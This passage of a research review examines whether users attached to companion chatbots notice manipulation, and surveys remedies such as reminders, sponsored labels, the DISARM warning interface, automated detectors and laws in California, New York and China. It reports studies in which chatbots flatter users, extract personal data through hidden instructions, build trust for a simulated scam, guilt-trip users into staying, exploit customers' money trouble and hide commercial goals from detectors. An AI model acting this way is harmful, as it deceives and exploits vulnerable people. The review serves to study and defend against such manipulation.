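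A result that fits the chain better is that people who considered the adviser more objective were more affected by its flattery. But participants could judge the adviser only from its reply, so some may have called it objective because they liked being told they were right. The researchers also asked how close the adviser seemed to the user, but in their article they name only objectivity as strengthening the effect.

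A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how people judged the conflict. If friendliness alone made people less critical, the warm replies should have had a stronger effect. However, we can infer little from one friendly message about the effects of a year of companionship.

### Trust in a simulated romance scam

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) also tested what happens when a chatbot wins people's trust for a hidden purpose. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, they simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam, keeping the conversations friendly rather than romantic. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI.

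By the end, participants reported more emotional trust in the AI and felt more connected to it. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. Ten people (about 46%) agreed when the AI asked, compared with four (18%) when the human asked.

Some participants briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them accepted an ordinary excuse and stopped worrying. One became suspicious because the replies were so kind, but believed the denial after asking about it. After learning the truth, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

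Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. About 11 would have done so by guessing. Participants must have had some useful clues that they had missed or explained away. The researchers suspect hindsight bias, meaning that oddities looked obvious only after people knew what to look for.

This study comes close to showing that attachment makes manipulation harder to notice, since people came to trust the AI over several days and set aside their doubts. But they missed that their partner was an AI, which users of companion apps already know. Those users may still miss the reason a companion recommends something, which the study did not test.

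The difference in how many people installed the app is also hard to interpret. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred one to the other. The human partners were university staff with two days of training and may have been less motivated than real scammers. The comparison also doesn't show that the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who did what it asked.

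### Noticing questions about personal data

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which 502 people each had one conversation with a chatbot. Some chatbots were ordinary, while others had hidden instructions to collect personal information. All the types with hidden instructions obtained more personal information than the ordinary ones.

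People thought the blunter chatbots asked for too much and saw them as a greater risk to their privacy. They were also more likely to say they had given these chatbots false or incomplete answers. They saw a more sociable type as less risky and found its questions about as relevant as those of the ordinary chatbots.

This suggests that a sociable manner can make a chatbot's purpose harder to notice. But the sociable chatbots obtained less information than the blunt ones, so people may simply have been right to see them as less of a threat. Also, the experiment tested a friendly manner rather than attachment, because each person had only one conversation.

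The results also raise doubts about the third link. People noticed that something was wrong but still revealed the most to the chatbots that made them most wary, although some of what they revealed was false.

### Attachment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and people using it for their own purposes. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They had AI models classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

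The most serious problems were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and about one in 2,100 showed signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. For example, some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

Among conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user seemed strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. These links were stronger than those for the user's vulnerability or reliance on Claude to cope with daily life.

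Most people who adopted false beliefs kept expressing them and showed no regret, so they probably had not realised that anything was wrong. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave one less often than average when they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted.

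These findings fit the idea that attachment makes bad guidance harder to notice, but there are other explanations. People in crisis may be more likely both to become attached to Claude and to adopt false beliefs. The AI models also rated attachment and disempowerment from the same conversation, and a long, emotional conversation contains more evidence of both.

This study is also hard to use as a measure of noticing because one of its signs of actual disempowerment was regret, such as a user writing that they should have followed their own intuition. A user who writes this has noticed the problem. Part of the link between attachment and actual disempowerment could therefore come from attached users being more willing to tell Claude that its advice had gone wrong.

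The study also did not find that Claude had a hidden aim. Users' beliefs became distorted most often because Claude agreed with what they already thought, and users often sought that agreement. These users failed to recognise bad guidance, which may or may not resemble failing to recognise manipulation.

Dohnány and colleagues think that this kind of agreement can create a feedback loop. They simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a language model played a worried employee and another played a chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows how a chatbot might strengthen a user's fears, but not how human attachment affects the process, because no humans took part.

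### Traits linked to giving way

Some people may be easier to influence whether or not they are attached to a chatbot. Sabour and colleagues tested for such differences in an experiment with chatbots that steered people towards harmful choices. In decisions about money, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift towards a harmful option (p = 0.03). People who doubt their own judgement may be quicker to defer to a confident adviser.

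People who trusted AI more made more harmful decisions about money, but this link fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09), as did the link between unemployment and these decisions (p = 0.08). Trust in AI is the trait that matters most to the chain, and the evidence here linking it to harmful decisions is weak.

People with a stronger sense of social obligation made better choices in emotional decisions (p = 0.008). People may also have become easier to influence as they worked through the situations (p = 0.06), perhaps because they grew more comfortable with the chatbot or got tired. This second result could also be chance.

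The researchers tested several traits in two kinds of decisions, so even the link with self-esteem could be due to chance. They also excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, some of whom may be among those most at risk from a manipulative companion. This analysis covered who made harmful choices, not who noticed the steering. Someone with low self-esteem might suspect that a chatbot is steering them but still trust its judgment over their own.

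Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people similarly across demographic groups and personalities. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more convinced that they were in the right, but only in one of the experiments. Anyone may be open to flattery, so individual traits may explain less of its effect.

### Influence without a bond

Some manipulation works without attachment. The curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested was as effective at keeping people in the chat after five minutes as after 15.

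People also often fail to notice steering by a chatbot they have just met. In the experiment on choosing books, about 78% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported no bias. Attachment could therefore raise that share by at most about 22 percentage points.

Respect for a chatbot's abilities may matter more than affection for it. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor. This is consistent with the findings about objectivity and authority. A user could follow bad advice from a general assistant because it seems clever and neutral, without feeling anything for it.

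Knowing a chatbot for a long time might even make its steering easier to notice, just as people can tell when an old friend is behaving oddly. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot with hidden goals for its conversations. Participants spent about 75 hours with it in total, or less than three and a half hours each on average.

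Participants noticed some of what Day was doing. Some felt "pushed" when it kept asking about their feelings, and saw its sudden changes of subject as Day taking control. When the researchers later revealed Day's goals, some people felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. The study shows that people can sense an agenda in a companion they have used for weeks, but it does not show how much of the steering they missed.

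Other users recognise manipulation and stay anyway. One user, for example, disliked a companion chatbot's pleas not to be abandoned but felt bad about replacing the chatbot.

Attachment may sometimes make manipulation harder to resist without making it harder to notice. A user may recognize a chatbot's message as a guilt trip and still stay because leaving feels cruel. Attachment could therefore make users easier to exploit even if it does not generally make manipulation harder to notice.

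### Missing manipulation or excusing it

None of these studies compared how often attached and unattached people notice the same manipulation. The claim that dependent users are worse at noticing it is therefore an inference from related findings.

A direct comparison would have to separate two possibilities. Attached users might be less able to tell when a companion is steering them, or they might be just as able but less willing to accuse it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can distinguish these. It uses a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

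d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people report steering when it is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often they report it when it isn't. z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling the two situations apart.

Suppose unattached users report steering in 40% of the conversations that contain it and 10% of those that don't, while attached users report it in 25% and 4%. The attached users miss more steering, but they also make fewer false accusations. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the unattached users, so they are no worse at telling the two kinds of conversation apart, but they need more evidence before they report steering.

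Researchers could test whether attachment makes manipulation harder to notice by giving people warm or cool chatbots for a month, then having some of the chatbots in each group promote a harmless product. If 22% of people noticed the promotion from a cool chatbot and 15% noticed it from a warm one, the trial would need about 480 people receiving the promotion from each type of chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, since Kirk and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people.

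Such a test would be harder to run with people who have had a companion for years. Researchers can't randomly assign a bond that already exists, though they could compare how well each person notices steering by their own companion and by an unfamiliar chatbot. Researchers would also have to deceive participants through a companion they love, and some participants might be badly hurt when they found out.

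## What reduces dependence and helps users see manipulation

Users might notice a companion chatbot's sales pitch if the app pointed it out, and someone still chatting at three in the morning might stop if the app mentioned the time. Lawmakers have mostly required reminders like these. Researchers have built tools that expose manipulation, and some companies have changed how their chatbots behave. Most of these remedies are new, and there is little evidence on how they affect people who already depend on a companion.

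### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

California, New York and China all require companion chatbots to remind at least some users that they are talking to an AI or of how long they have been chatting.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who gets regular reminders | Users the company knows are minors | All users | All users |
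| How often | At least every three hours | At the start of a chat (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | After every two hours of continuous use |
| What the reminder covers | Taking a break; the chatbot is not human | The user is not talking to a human | How long the user has been chatting |

California's law, SB 243, mainly protects minors. The enacted text (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) requires companies to give break reminders to users they know are minors. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, according to a January 2026 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Companies must also publish their procedures for responding to suicidal users and report the number of crisis referrals to the state each year (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). Those reports will be a poor measure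 of dependence, since a dependent user may never mention suicide.

An early, stricter version of the bill would have required reminders for all users. It would also have required reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do (both requirements are in an earlier analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee). Legislators dropped the rule on rewards and engagement, which dealt most directly with how apps keep people using them.

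New York's law covers adults too. It requires a notice that users are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *§ 1702. Notifications*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

China's rules also forbid companies to pander to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Companies may not use psychological manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user shows signs of dependence, the company must display a prominent reminder that AI is producing the replies. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces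 Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists the two-hour reminder as another measure for dependent users only, but the full text applies it to everyone.

Chinese authorities can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for refusing to comply, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. These fines are tiny for a company such as ByteDance, so the power to shut down a service is a much stronger threat.

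Reminders every two or three hours will miss many people who are becoming attached. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew more attached while chatting for only five to ten minutes each weekday, so they would never have seen a reminder. New York's opening notice would have reached them, but users generally already know that they are talking to software.

Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI might help even if they already know it. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), the New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people start to treat an AI like a human even though they know what it is, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. This fits the theory that people first respond to a chatbot's message as if a person had sent it and only then reflect that a machine did, since a reminder could prompt that reflection.

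The same interruption could hurt lonely users. If a widower finds a chat comforting because he feels heard, a notice that no human is listening may take away some of that comfort and remind him how alone he is. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that AI can help people feel heard, but that labelling it as AI weakens the effect.

Reminding users that a chatbot is not a person might not protect them much, even if it makes the chatbot less comforting. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but flattering advice swayed them just as much. Other users confide in a chatbot because no person is listening, and a reminder might encourage them to confide more. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by randomly assigning lonely companion users to see the notices or not, then tracking their mood, attachment and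 use over several months.

### Labels on sponsored advice

Unlike a notice that a chatbot is not human, a "Sponsored" label gives users information about what the company behind the chatbot wants, but it made little difference in the book-choosing experiment by Salvi and colleagues. When participants saw a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw labels on those books, the share who chose one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

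Based on the two groups' standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. But even with a 12-point fall, people would still have chosen sponsored books far more often than they did with a chatbot that described every book neutrally (26.8%).

Many people also seem not to have taken the labels into account. After the researchers explained the sponsorship, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by 5 percentage points in the labelled group, about as much as in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot without labels. If people in the labelled group had already considered the sponsorship, the explanation should have changed fewer of their decisions.

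A "Sponsored" label reveals the commercial motive behind a recommendation, but not how the chatbot steers the user toward it. Someone who sees the label beside a warm description of a novel still can't tell that the chatbot has made the other novels sound dull.

### Pointing out tactics during the chat

Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that names each manipulation tactic as a chatbot uses it. They tested it on 488 US adults who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take big risks.

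All participants talked to the same manipulative chatbot, but the researchers randomly assigned about half to see DISARM's warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, this group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When participants clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed how many replies had been manipulative.

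Before and after the chat, participants rated how true they thought the harmful view was, from 0 to 100. Their ratings rose by 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase. People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, versus 5.0) and rated its advice as more biased (5.6 versus 4.3).

The warnings worked much better here than the "Sponsored" labels did on books, but the labels weren't the only difference between the two experiments. People who learned that the chatbot had a harmful aim had a strong reason to resist it, whereas a sponsored book can still be a good read. The researchers tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so a single blunt warning might have achieved much of the effect.

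Even with the warnings, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they didn't push back at all. People who more often went along with the chatbot tended to shift further towards its view (a correlation of 0.28), though this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

DISARM took its tags from the chatbot's own plan, in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real user wouldn't have that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies, and a language model hardly agreed with them. A tool that relied on such a model would often flag innocent replies and miss manipulative ones.

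The study also had no group that saw warnings about an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them distrust any advice that carries a warning. Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups after the study, so exposing one bad chatbot may make people warier of good ones.

People attached to a companion might respond quite differently from people who have just met an adviser. Some users already recognise a companion's guilt trips and stay anyway. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They suggest that in serious cases a tool should help the user leave.

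### Detecting manipulation automatically

A usable version of DISARM would need software that can recognise manipulation without seeing the chatbot's instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can do this with chatbots that advise a company's customers.

In one example, an airline passenger who was very short of money asked a chatbot whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the chatbot recommended the refund every time the researchers asked. When they told it to promote the voucher, it cited the passenger's money trouble as a reason to take the voucher.

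The researchers built 540 such scenarios and tested 15 language models on them. They recorded which option each model preferred, then told it to promote the other one. They also varied one sentence in the customer's message, so that one customer said money was extremely tight and another said it was not an issue.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine openly available models, giving the chatbot a goal raised exploitation by 10 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for those without, and by 7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

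Customers who had nobody to talk to did not face more exploitation than those with friends and family. But when a chatbot exploited a customer's answer about whether they had people to talk to, it most often offered itself as someone to rely on. A companion chatbot could deepen dependence with the same offer.

Models can resist such instructions. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most about 2% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who were not.

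The researchers then trained two small language models to detect exploitation. Given only the chatbot's reply, the better model told an exploitative sales pitch from an ordinary one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was also given the customer's message, it was right 83% of the time. General-purpose models without special training were right at most 62% of the time.

A detector that is 83% accurate would still raise many false alarms if exploitation were uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sales pitches were exploitative and the detector was right about 83% of each kind. It would flag 83 exploitative pitches and 153 ordinary ones, so about two in three warnings would be wrong. A user who saw that many false alarms might start to ignore the warnings.

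The researchers also tested whether detectors could tell if a chatbot was pushing an option because the company had given it a goal or was doing so without one. This was easier than recognising exploitation when the goal was open, but much harder when it was hidden. Detectors were scored on how often they rated a pitch that came from a company's goal above one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on chatbots with open goals scored 95% on similar chatbots. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide their goal and sound balanced, the score fell to 61%, and to 53% for models the detectors had not seen in training. Two people who judged 50 of these replies got 56% and 66% right, little better than chance.

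The detectors recognised exploitation about as well when the chatbot's goal was hidden as they had before. A user could therefore get a warning that a reply exploited their worries, even if nobody could prove that the company had ordered it. Training the detectors on hidden goals as well raised their score for unfamiliar models from 53% to 84%, but a company could invent new ways to hide its goals. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals.

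These results may not apply to companion chatbots. Each test was a single reply to a made-up customer choosing between two options, while a companion can influence a user over months of chats. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability they weren't trained on, so one trained on money trouble might miss a companion that exploits grief.

### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Warnings still leave users to resist a chatbot's manipulation themselves. Companies could make the chatbot less clingy, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests this would help. Cooler chatbots caused less separation distress than warm ones, and users' emotional and social health was no worse. A company could probably tone down a chatbot's claims to have feelings without harming the average user, although the trial is weaker evidence about people in crisis.

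The case for letting users leave without pressure to stay is even clearer, because someone who types "goodnight" has already decided to go. China now requires companies to offer an easy way out, stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. Read literally, this bans the curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested as well as cruder pleas to stay. The wellness app in their study already let users leave without such pressure.

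In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT chats, and in October it updated the default model to discourage unhealthy emotional reliance. The company estimated that the update reduced replies that broke its guidelines on such reliance by about 80%. In its automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 97% of the new model's replies met the guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version.

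These figures describe ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI scored itself against its own guidelines. They don't measure the effect on users, who might depend just as much on a chatbot that now encourages them to see friends. To show a benefit, OpenAI could have given the update to a random half of users first and compared how both halves were sleeping, socialising and controlling their use a few months later.

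Shi and colleagues want chatbots to regularly encourage people to share their worries with a friend, relative or professional. Using AI to rehearse a particular conversation makes people more likely to have it. A prompt that helps someone plan a call to their sister may therefore work better than a general suggestion to talk to someone, though neither will help much if the person has nobody to call.

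They also propose limiting how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, because memory builds familiarity. The evidence for this is weaker. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot memory made little difference to most outcomes. Forgetting could also do harm, for instance if a grieving user had to explain every evening that her husband had died.

### Limits for children and teenagers

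Many of the strictest measures apply only to minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed a set of laws in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors and requires a parent's consent before children under 14 use other companions. Companies there must also offer a special mode for minors with time limits and tools for parents to block characters and restrict spending.

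In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. If the company knows a teenager's age, this prevents them from spending the night talking to a romantic character on that app, but they can still open ChatGPT or give a false date of birth elsewhere.

SB 243 has a similar weakness. Its duties towards minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that avoids finding out has fewer duties. China closes this gap by requiring companies to take effective steps to identify minors, but this means collecting more information about all users.

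It is not yet clear whether these limits reduce dependence or just move it to other apps. Researchers could test this by comparing teenagers in California with those in states that have no session limits, before and after the new laws take effect. They would need to measure all chatbot use and time with friends, since teenagers who spend less time on one app may have moved to another.

### What restrictions can take away

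Restricting companion chatbots may free one user from a harmful habit but take away another's main source of comfort. Some students said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Among older people in Guangzhou, using AI for company was linked to feeling less lonely, especially for those with the weakest human ties. Neither survey proves that chatbots helped, but a ban may be hardest on people who have the least support elsewhere.

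China's regulators recognise this to some extent. Their rules encourage companies to expand companionship for older people, and require guidance and clear risk warnings for them rather than a ban. Yet Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent removed its users' custom characters on 30 June, and that ByteDance and Alibaba set their removals for 15 July, the day the rules came into force. The rules may not have caused these removals, but a company facing new duties may find it cheaper to close a feature than to make it safer. The removals also took companions away from users who had done nothing harmful.

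Evidence from Replika suggests that a sudden change in a companion's personality can itself cause grief, so gradual changes would probably do less harm. A company could make its companion less clingy over several weeks, keep the personality that users know and direct people in distress to human help.

### General assistants and the scope of the rules

Rules for companion apps could miss most people who seek emotional support from AI, because many more of them use general assistants. Shi and colleagues argue that SB 243 focuses on platforms designed for companionship and should also clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They accept that its definition of a companion chatbot is fairly broad, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would apply to companies offering chatbots such as ChatGPT. The law's scope may remain disputed until regulators or courts interpret the definition.

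China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt work assistants, study tools and customer service only if these do not provide such interaction. The rules may or may not cover an assistant that someone uses for spreadsheets but also confides in.

Shi and colleagues also object that the rules deal with one session at a time, while people's habits change over months. They propose that assistants tell new users that emotional support from AI may change whom they turn to in future, and notify them when a practical conversation becomes an emotional one. The second notice would reach someone who asks for help with an email and ends up talking about their marriage, but it might also embarrass them into silence just as they begin to open up. If the notices appeared whenever someone mentioned a bad day, people would probably soon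 dismiss them without reading, as they do with cookie banners.
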